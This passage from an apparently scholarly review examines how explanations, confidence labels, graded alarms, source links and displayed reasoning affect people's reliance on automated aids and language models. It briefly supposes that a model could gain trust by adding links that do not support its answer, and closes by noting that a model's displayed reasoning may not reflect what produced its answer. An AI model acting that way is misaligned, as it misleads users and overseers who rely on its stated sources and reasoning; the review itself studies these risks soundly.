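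There is no sign that the sentence helped. People with and without it were about equally accurate and took a similar number of steps (16.5 and 15.1). When the aid was wrong, people who saw the sentence followed it on 74% of trials and those who did not followed it on 68%, which was also not a significant difference. However, trust was higher with the sentence, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 (p = .03). With 126 participants, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement in accuracy of half a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one.

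People paused for longer when the sentence first appeared, taking 2.3 seconds before their next move instead of 1.7, so they did not simply ignore it. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not have needed the explanation, because once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time with or without it. Alternatively, keeping track of the ships may have left them too little capacity to use the explanation.

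Another possible problem is that the sentence covered only the highlighted ship. To judge whether the aid had picked the right one, a participant also needed the counts for the other five ships, or a record of their past moves, but had to rely on memory.

Better checking would also have helped less here than in the vehicle task. An explanation that helps people override an aid is most useful when they know something the aid does not. People found the hostile ship and its behaviour about 50% of the time without the aid and 75% of the time with it, while the aid alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. In the vehicle task, students who had both a recommendation and the additional information were right on 91% of missions, more often than the aid alone or students without a recommendation.

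### Information that people can check

These results may depend on whether people could check the new information against evidence from outside the aid. Information that only repeats the aid's reasoning should be less helpful for catching its mistakes, and might persuade people to accept more of them.

| Information added | What people could compare it with | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
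| RoboLeader's reason, first experiment | The commander's messages about the same hazard | Much lower |
| Age of the report, first experiment | The same messages, but with no guidance on what the age meant | Higher than with the reason alone |
| RoboLeader's reasons and weights, second experiment | The messages and the hazards on both routes | No clear change |
| The aid's calculation, vehicle task | The conditions on the map | No significant change on average |
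| Cause of a disruption, route task by Harbarth and colleagues | The map, but the question was where the disruption was | Higher |
| Count of a ship's moves, hostile-ship task | Their own memory of earlier moves | No clear change |

The largest benefit and the clearest harm fit this idea. RoboLeader gave a hazard as its reason, and people could tell from the commander's messages whether the hazard was still there. In the route task, the reasons left out the location, the one thing people had to check.

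Two other results count against the simple idea that reasons help whenever people can check them. Students in the vehicle task could compare every number with the map and still accepted about as much wrong advice. Participants in RoboLeader's second experiment also had the commander's messages, and the reasons made no clear difference. Being able to check an aid's reasons doesn't help people who don't check them, or who have already noticed the problem without them.

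The distinction between checking and repeating is also not sharp. In the first experiment, RoboLeader's reason helped even though it repeated an icon that was already on the map. This seems to be because it pointed people towards evidence that could contradict the reason.

All this is an interpretation of experiments designed for other purposes. The tasks differ in many ways, and once we know that a display worked, it is easy to decide that it was checkable. Short's two weather experiments come closest to a direct test, because only one of them had raw data that could reveal a wrong forecast, but they support this interpretation only weakly.

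Researchers could use RoboLeader to test whether reasons work by prompting people to check the advice. Everyone would get the same reason, but only some would have the commander's latest message about that hazard kept on the screen beside it. If the idea is right, people should reject more of the wrong advice when the message is there. They should also do better with the reason and the message together than with the message alone, since otherwise the message alone would explain the improvement.

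## Showing how confident or how accurate the automation is

An operator with several jobs to do cannot check the reasons for every recommendation. Showing operators how likely the aid is to be right could help them choose which recommendations to check and which to accept straight away.

The two main forms of this information are overall reliability and confidence. Overall reliability is the share of an aid's recommendations that are correct. Designers can state it in advance, as Gegoff and colleagues did before each block of missions. Confidence information changes from one recommendation to the next. Both differ from warnings about uncertainty in the environment, such as Mercado's messages about fog, which concern only one of the aid's inputs.

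An aid that is 80% reliable overall might be right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 65% of the time in the other half. An operator who knows only the overall figure has no reason to treat one recommendation differently from another. Confidence information would show the operator which half each case belongs to.

### Pilots flying into ice

The best-known result in favour of showing confidence information comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a graph of its current confidence, which could be high, variable or low.

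Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Tatasciore and colleagues report that these pilots were also less prone to automation bias, and that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. This difference helps explain the result. Pilots commonly reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was a good rule even though a quarter of that advice was right.

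If each recommendation had only one alternative, and high and low confidence were equally common, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57% of the time. A pilot who followed it when its confidence was high and did the opposite when its confidence was low would be right 82% of the time. Users of most aids could not improve their accuracy so easily, because few designers would let an aid recommend something that is probably wrong.

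### When a label changes the best decision

A confidence label is useful only if it gives the operator a reason to do something different. Let q be the chance that the present recommendation is right, and let accepting wrong advice cost L times as much as rejecting right advice. Accepting then costs (1 − q)L on average and rejecting costs q, so an operator with no other information should accept when

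q > L / (1 + L)

If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the threshold for accepting advice is 50%. If it is three times as bad (L = 3), the threshold is 75%. Two confidence labels lead to different best decisions only when the threshold lies between them. For the icing aid's labels of 25% and 89%, the threshold does so when L is between a third and about eight. For labels of 60% and 90%, it does so only when L is between 1.5 and 9.

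The table shows this for an aid that gives 100 recommendations, of which 50 have a 60% chance of being right and 50 have a 90% chance. Rejecting a correct recommendation counts as a loss of one unit.

| Cost of accepting wrong advice | Accept everything | Reject everything | Accept only the 90% advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 35 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 45 |
| 10 | 250 | 75 | 80 |

When both mistakes are equally harmful, an operator who follows the pilots' rule and rejects low-confidence advice does worse than one who ignores the labels, because someone with no other information is still better off following advice that is right 60% of the time. The labels are useful in the middle row, but not when wrong advice is so dangerous that even a 10% risk is too high.

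Most operators do know something else, because they can work on the problem themselves. Suppose an operator's own answers are right 83% of the time, the operator and the aid make their mistakes independently, and the two disagree. The chance that the aid is right is

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a]

where a is the operator's own accuracy. At 60% confidence this comes to about 24%, so the operator should keep their own answer. At 90% it comes to 65%, so they should give way to the aid. The same labels that are useless to an operator who cannot judge the advice can therefore help one who can.

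Labels can also show operators which recommendations are worth checking. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation counts as a loss of one unit, and a check that finds any error counts as a loss of 0.2. Without labels, an operator using this aid should check everything, for a loss of 20 units per 100 recommendations. With labels, the operator can check only the 50 recommendations labelled 60%, for a loss of 10 units, and accept five mistakes among the rest, for a total loss of 15. If a check counts as a loss of less than 0.1, checking everything is best with or without labels. Confidence labels should therefore help most when people are too busy to check everything.

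### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of the students on every mission whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They used words to save the students the effort of interpreting numbers, but taught them beforehand that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%. In each block of 100 missions, 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations were wrong, as were 5 of the 50 "highly confident" ones.

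Students with the labels did no better overall. They accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without labels. Sensitivity was almost identical (1.98 and 1.99), and decision time, workload, trust and usability did not differ significantly. The fuller display had much clearer effects in the same experiment, with a partial eta squared of .34 for the hit rate, .16 for sensitivity and .18 for bias towards agreeing.

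The students took the labels into account. The next table shows how they responded on missions with each label, averaged over the sparse and fuller displays. The best values of c come from the formula used earlier for the aid as a whole, which treats both mistakes as equally serious.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
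| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best value of c | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Time taken for a right decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

When the aid's advice was labelled "somewhat confident", students accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong. They also took longer and reported more workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. Each of the two confidence labels appeared on half of the missions, so students' greater caution under one roughly offset their greater readiness to agree under the other. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the overall result might be different if the "somewhat confident" label were rare.

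The students leaned towards agreeing about as much as they should have on "somewhat confident" missions, but they were far too reluctant to agree on "highly confident" ones. Their rates on the highly confident missions work out to about 88% correct decisions, while accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%. The rejection rate for highly confident advice is imprecise because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with that label, but the students clearly did not use the label as fully as they could have.

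Even perfect use of the labels would have helped the students only a little. In the signal detection model, a student with a d′ of 2 and the best possible cut-off makes the right decision 87.3% of the time without labels and 88.8% with them. An experiment that compares two groups of about 65 people could easily fail to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The result is therefore good evidence that these labels had no large benefit, but it is little evidence about labels that better distinguish right advice from wrong.

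On "somewhat confident" missions, students rejected about as much wrong advice with the sparse display (74%) as with the fuller one (75%). Tatasciore and colleagues had also expected the labels to work together with the fuller display, because a student who saw that the aid was only somewhat confident would have a reason to study the bar graphs and might then find the error.

Part of the reason may be that the students had no second task, so they gained little by saving their effort for doubtful recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments where graded information helped, people did have a second task.

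### Alarms with more than two levels

Some of those experiments used alarms. An ordinary alarm is either silent or sounding, and engineers usually set it to go off at slight signs of trouble so that it misses very little. Many of its alerts are then false, and operators start to ignore them. A graded alarm sorts alerts by how likely they are to be real, for example into yellow warnings and red alarms.

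In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students calculated orders for chemicals while a monitoring system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not check it. Repairing a good container and ignoring a faulty one carried the same penalty. After practising, the students learned how often each kind of alert was right.

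All three systems gave 68 alerts but divided them differently. The numbers of mistakes in this table are calculated from the average response rates, assuming that students chose at random among alerts of the same kind because they had no other information.

| | Alerts, and share that were right | Alerts students acted on | Expected mistakes | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | 68 (43%) | 38 | 35 | 29 |
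| Yellow and red | 52 (29%) and 16 (88%) | 12 and 16 | 22 | 17 |
| Yellow, amber and red | 34 (18%), 18 (50%) and 16 (88%) | 1, 12 and 16 | 18 | 17 |

The grades on these alarms fell on both sides of the 50% threshold, so they changed the best decision. With the plain alarm, more than half the alerts were false, so students would have made the fewest mistakes by ignoring them all. With red and yellow alerts, they could act on one kind and ignore the other. Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarms, and fewer still with the extra amber level.

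The extra level gave students no better strategy, since an amber alert was as likely to be false as real. The extra level seems to have helped by making the yellow warnings so unreliable that students stopped guessing at them. Wiczorek and colleagues note that students may have treated the system as a plain alarm with a stricter setting, in which case a simpler design might work as well.

The improvement came from fewer needless repairs; students missed about as many faulty containers as before. In a real plant, a miss is often the more dangerous mistake. If a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless repair, the operator of the two-colour system should act on the yellow warnings too. Every alert then calls for the same response, so the colours no longer help an operator who cannot check.

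Graded alerts may also help operators who can check the raw data decide where to spend their time. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants compare alerts with the raw data. Checking made their responses to alerts more accurate with both plain and graded alarms, but it reduced their performance on the second task only with the plain alarm. Combining graded alerts with the chance to check them gave the best results.

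### Precise information that people hardly used

Labels can fail even when they sharply separate right advice from wrong. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants decided whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In one experiment, the aid gave its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In another, it gave only the colour.

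The numbers carried a great deal of information. The aid's evidence followed a bell curve around +1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two colours are equally likely, the odds that an answer with strength x is right are therefore

e^(3x) to 1

When the aid's answer has a strength of 2.14, the odds that it is right are about 600 to 1, but at a strength of 0.2 it is right only about 65% of the time. People working alone were right about 84% of the time, so it would have made sense for them to follow the aid's strong answers and rely mostly on their own eyes when its evidence was very weak.

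They apparently did not. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 when it gave numbers and by 0.55 when it gave only the colour, and the two gains did not differ reliably. Had participants combined the aid's evidence with their own in the best way, their d′ would have been

√(2.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.6

where 2.0 is roughly their own sensitivity and 3.0 is the aid's. With the numbers they reached only about 2.6. They were right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the aid gave. Scoring points for right answers, in a third experiment, made little difference.

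Participants knew that a higher number meant a more reliable answer, but not how much more reliable. To test whether this limited performance, Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, also gave the information as odds, as a confidence rating and in words. Participants performed about equally well with every format but far below the best possible level, so a clearer scale is evidently not enough to close the gap.

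How well people use an aid also depends on how good it is. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's decisions, while an aid with 60% reliability did not. Yet people made nearly the best possible use of the poor aid, which deserved little weight, and missed much of the benefit they could have got from the better ones. The students in the vehicle task similarly handled "somewhat confident" advice well but gave "highly confident" advice too little weight. In both tasks, people seem to need more help accepting very reliable advice than doubting mediocre advice.

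Confidence information has not reliably provided that help. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested it in a simulation where people had to avoid other ships. The aid was highly reliable, and people who followed it kept a safer distance. Some recommendations came with a confidence measure that reflected how difficult the situation was, but people followed those recommendations no more often, and their manoeuvres were no safer. The percentages in the later experiment by Pharmer and colleagues had no clear effect either. If following the aid is the best choice even in difficult situations, a confidence measure can help only if it leads people to follow the aid when they otherwise wouldn't.

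Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, studied people choosing prescription drug insurance plans with the help of an aid. Price first measured how much attention people needed for confidence displays such as numbers, pie charts and pictures of faces, then tested how the displays affected decisions. The type of display did not affect trust, and people who saw no confidence display did about as well as those who did. Price concludes that designers should compare any confidence display with no display before investing in it, since accurate confidence estimates are difficult to produce.

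### Telling people how accurate an aid is

Stating an aid's overall accuracy is simpler than showing its confidence, because the figure stays the same. But some measures of accuracy are poor guides to action. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, distinguish the share of all responses that are right from the automation's hit rate and its predictive value. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm, and the predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. When an alarm sounds, a person needs to know the predictive value.

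An aid's hit rate can be very different from the share of its alarms that are real. In an example from Du and colleagues, an airport scanner detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. In 10,000 bags, it will sound 95 alarms for the 100 real threats and 495 for the 9,900 harmless bags, so only 16% of its alarms are real. To work this out from the hit rate, a security officer would also need to know how rare threats are and do the calculation.

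Du and colleagues tested different figures for an alarm's accuracy with 60 people who controlled a simulated drone swarm while looking for threats in photographs. Participants could see only one task at a time, so they had to decide whether an alarm was worth switching tasks for. People who knew the alarm's predictive values or overall success rate relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than people who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. An accuracy figure can therefore help if people can act on it without further calculation.

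Using a hit rate as the accuracy figure may explain much of the impairment reported in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024). Members of the public searched 200 breast X-rays, 12 of which contained a cancer. About 600 participants had an aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas, and another 44 worked without one. Depending on the version, the aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. Half the people with an aid learned this hit rate beforehand.

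People who knew the figure raised more false alarms (p = .002) and were worse at telling images with a cancer from images without one (p = .02). They missed as many cancers as people who didn't know it. The harm was small, with disclosure accounting for only 1% or 2% of the variation in scores. False alarms rose with the 33% and 67% versions of the aid but not with the 83% version.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the aid's accuracy made people rely on it too much. The wording could have encouraged this. Participants with the best aid read that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time", which is easy to misread as meaning that 83% of the boxes are right. The aid also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, and only 10 of its 58 boxes (17%) marked a cancer. For the weakest aid, the figure was 7%.

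But there was no harm at 83%, where it should have been greatest if an impressive number had made people rely too much on the aid. Kunar and colleagues mention that people who learned of a low accuracy may instead have stopped using the aid. The comparison with people who had no aid fits this explanation better. With the 33% version, people who did not know its accuracy raised fewer false alarms than people without an aid, while those who knew it performed much like people without one. Perhaps those who did not know the accuracy took the absence of a box as a sign that an image was healthy, which it nearly always was, and those who knew it did not find the absence reassuring. Kunar and colleagues did not measure trust, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

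The finding shows that one kind of accuracy figure can make decisions worse, at least among people without medical training. It does not show that people are better off not knowing how accurate an aid is. A fairer test of disclosure would tell one group what share of boxes mark a cancer and what share of images without a box contain a cancer.

### Mistakes the aid does not notice

Confidence information also has to be accurate. In the vehicle experiment it was, because Tatasciore and colleagues decided in advance how many right and wrong recommendations would carry each label. A real aid has to estimate its confidence from the information available to it. If it does not account for rain on a vehicle's path, the rain will not lower its confidence, and it may be "highly confident" in the recommendation that most needs checking. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this would be a problem because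 people adjust their reliance to the label.

A few such mistakes would make the labels worthless. Of every 100 recommendations in that experiment, 50 were labelled "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and 50 were labelled "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. Suppose the aid had labelled ten of the 20 wrong "somewhat confident" recommendations "highly confident" instead. Then 45 of 60 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of 40 "somewhat confident" ones would have been right, which is 75% in both cases. Students would still have checked the "somewhat confident" advice more carefully, even though it would have been no more likely to be wrong.

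## Explanations from machine learning systems and language models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance what the aid would recommend and which reasons it would show. A machine learning system instead derives its own rule from examples, and the rule can be too complicated for even its developers to follow. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed ways to explain the outputs of such systems and have tested many of them on users. Much as in the vehicle task, explanations tend to make people accept more advice but seldom help them reject more of the wrong advice.

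### What explanations add to a prediction

Suppose a system predicts from sensor readings that a pump is about to fail. A feature attribution shows how much each reading contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the readings that would have reversed the prediction. An example-based explanation shows pumps that had similar readings and then failed.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used a random-effects model to combine 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose correctly from a fixed set of options. Haag excluded experiments in which the same person tried several kinds of help, because practice with one could affect the results with the next.

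Most of the benefit of advice with explanations came from the advice itself. People who had both did better than people with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice without explanations by only 0.09. If people with advice alone made 75% of their decisions correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would raise the average to about 75.9%.

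Even the gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, researchers excluded many participants from the analysis or did not describe how they had assigned people to groups. Adding explanations improved performance by 0.28 in the studies at high risk of bias, by 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and by 0.05 in those at low risk, where the gain was not significant (p = .38). Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06). By contrast, the benefit of advice with explanations over no advice was, if anything, larger in the low-risk studies.

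No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first differed significantly from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another (p = .49). Haag suggests that the benefit depends on whether an explanation suits the task. Counterfactuals, for instance, might help someone exploring how a system works but be of little use to someone who has to sort cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not test this idea.

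Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached similar averages in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but from far less evidence, as they found only nine suitable articles.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Advice with explanations against no advice (95% confidence interval) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
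| Advice with explanations against advice alone (95% confidence interval) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Participants in the second comparison | 999 | 7,706 |

The estimated gain from explanations barely changed between 2022 and 2026, but it became much more precise. The 2022 data were compatible with a modest benefit or a slight harm. The newer data rule out an average benefit as large as 0.2, the usual benchmark for a small effect. The definition of an explanation also changed, as Schemmer and colleagues counted displays of the system's confidence as explanations, whereas Haag included some of them in the comparison group.

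Both syntheses measured the share of all decisions that were right, so they cannot show how people treated wrong advice. A preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, using four displays of increasing detail. For each percentage-point rise in acceptance of right advice, rejection of wrong advice fell by about 0.88 points. It would have fallen by 1 point if people had simply become more willing to agree, so the more detailed displays hardly helped them tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy would still have risen, because the system was right about three times as often as it was wrong. The fall in rejection of wrong advice was too small to detect statistically, as in several of the vehicle experiments.

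Explanations may also fail to help people who know too little about the task to judge them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. This comparison is less direct than Haag's because the experiments with and without explanations differed in other ways.

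Results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one study of bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

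### A test with maintenance data

Rajabiyazdi, whose meta-analysis found no reliable benefit of transparency, also ran an experiment with a machine learning aid. The aid used sensor data to predict the condition of a hydraulic system's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, so that engineers could replace parts when they wore out instead of on a fixed schedule. Rajabiyazdi configured the aid's decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, to be easy to understand.

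In Rajabiyazdi's experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used an automated aid to judge which of three states a component was in. Each student worked with a graph of how heavily the aid had weighted its inputs, with the decision rules, and with both together. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the rationale improved the students' reliance on the aid, trust, performance or workload. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because it had so few students, but the result is consistent with the small average effect that Haag found. Rajabiyazdi also cites a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which people who saw more of a system's rationale reported understanding it better but performed worse.

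### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these details affect people who do not know the answer. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious model called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

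| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right decisions overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Minutes spent when Theta was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes spent when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Adding explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and did not significantly change how long they took. Adding sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which few displays in earlier experiments did. People also took longer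 with sources, by about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

People opened at least one source link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Part of this difference may be because people who opened links were more careful to begin with. Even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

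Some participants wrote that they became suspicious when an answer came without links. This suspicion could explain part of the difference between answers with and without sources. It also means a model could gain trust by adding links that do not support its answer. Kim and colleagues tested only good sources and warn that poor ones might do harm.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the model is. In this experiment, adding one made people accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If people responded the same way to other models, and rejecting a right answer was as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the explanation would help whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven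 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Explanations can also expose a mistake. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. People could spot these contradictions without knowing the subject, which is not true of most errors.

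In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about 320 people received an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation from a language model. They followed the prediction more often when the explanation was neutral or mildly persuasive, but this increase tapered off when the text was extremely persuasive. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy.

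People who already doubt a system may be more likely to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on a system used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, so checking the evidence could also have lowered people's opinion of the system. But if distrust leads people to check, links to sources will be least useful to people who trust a system too readily, even though they need those links most.

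### Showing the model's reasoning

Many newer language models generate a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving their answer. Showing users this text seems a natural way to make a model transparent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

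Palod and colleagues compared several ways of explaining a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew some of the subject matter, but most could not solve such problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Each group had about 25 people. The d′ values below are approximate because they come from group averages.

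| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones, much like students with the fuller vehicle display. People accepted more wrong answers only with the one-sided argument, and that increase was small. The paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right is stronger than these figures support.

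The researchers recommend giving arguments on both sides, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But these arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger test, especially as the arguments gave people reasons both to accept the answer and to doubt it.

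People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to the explanations' value. When participants rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers as right, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A trace that people found unhelpful seems to have been a useful sign that the answer was wrong.

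Full traces also take effort to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated raw traces from DeepSeek R1, the model that Palod and colleagues used, as harder to understand than summaries or explanations written afterwards. They also rated the traces highest for mental demand, effort and frustration. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users complained that traces were long and repetitive, and that they lost track when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Unlike the graphs in the vehicle task, full traces seem to add to workload, which is a good reason to show summaries.

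### Finding mistakes in displayed reasoning

The format of a model's reasoning may affect how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in six formats. The researchers planted one error in some of the texts, and participants had to find it or report that there was none.

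| Format | Preferred by | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
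| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning worked best, although slightly more people preferred the format that began with a plan. Lim and colleagues emphasise that the more structured formats caused more false alarms, but each rate comes from only about 25 responses, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% could be only two false alarms against five. The differences in locating errors are large enough to take more seriously, though the errors were not planted in the same problems for every format.

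Choosing a format by asking users what they like is therefore risky. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) split reasoning into self-contained steps. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and could correct it. They rated this version as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The design makes checking easier in principle, but these ratings do not show that people catch more errors with it.

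Lim's participants knew they were looking for mistakes in problems with definite answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgements, which are harder to verify. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

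Participants flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound reasoning, so they were only moderately good at noticing missing steps. Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning.

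The experiment also tested how confidently the reasoning was worded. Participants reported errors in 50% of cases when it used words such as "might" and "possibly", 47% when the wording was neutral, and 41% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording significantly reduced error reports compared with neutral wording, but did not change people's agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues interpret this as a loss of scrutiny. However, people flagged about 58% of the flawed reasoning on average, and the three percentages are too low to cover only that, so they must include the sound reasoning too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than less able to spot them. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss some real errors. Hedged wording differed little from neutral wording, so the evidence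 supports avoiding confident language more than it supports adding hedges. Kim and colleagues similarly report that in earlier experiments only some ways of expressing a model's uncertainty helped people rely on it appropriately.

### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

The bar graph in the vehicle task showed the numbers the aid had used. If the graph left out the rain, the calculation had left it out too, so a student who noticed the omission had found a real fault. A language model's reasoning is text the model generates, which may not match the process that produced the answer. The text might include an adjustment for rain that had no effect on the recommendation, or omit a factor that affected it.

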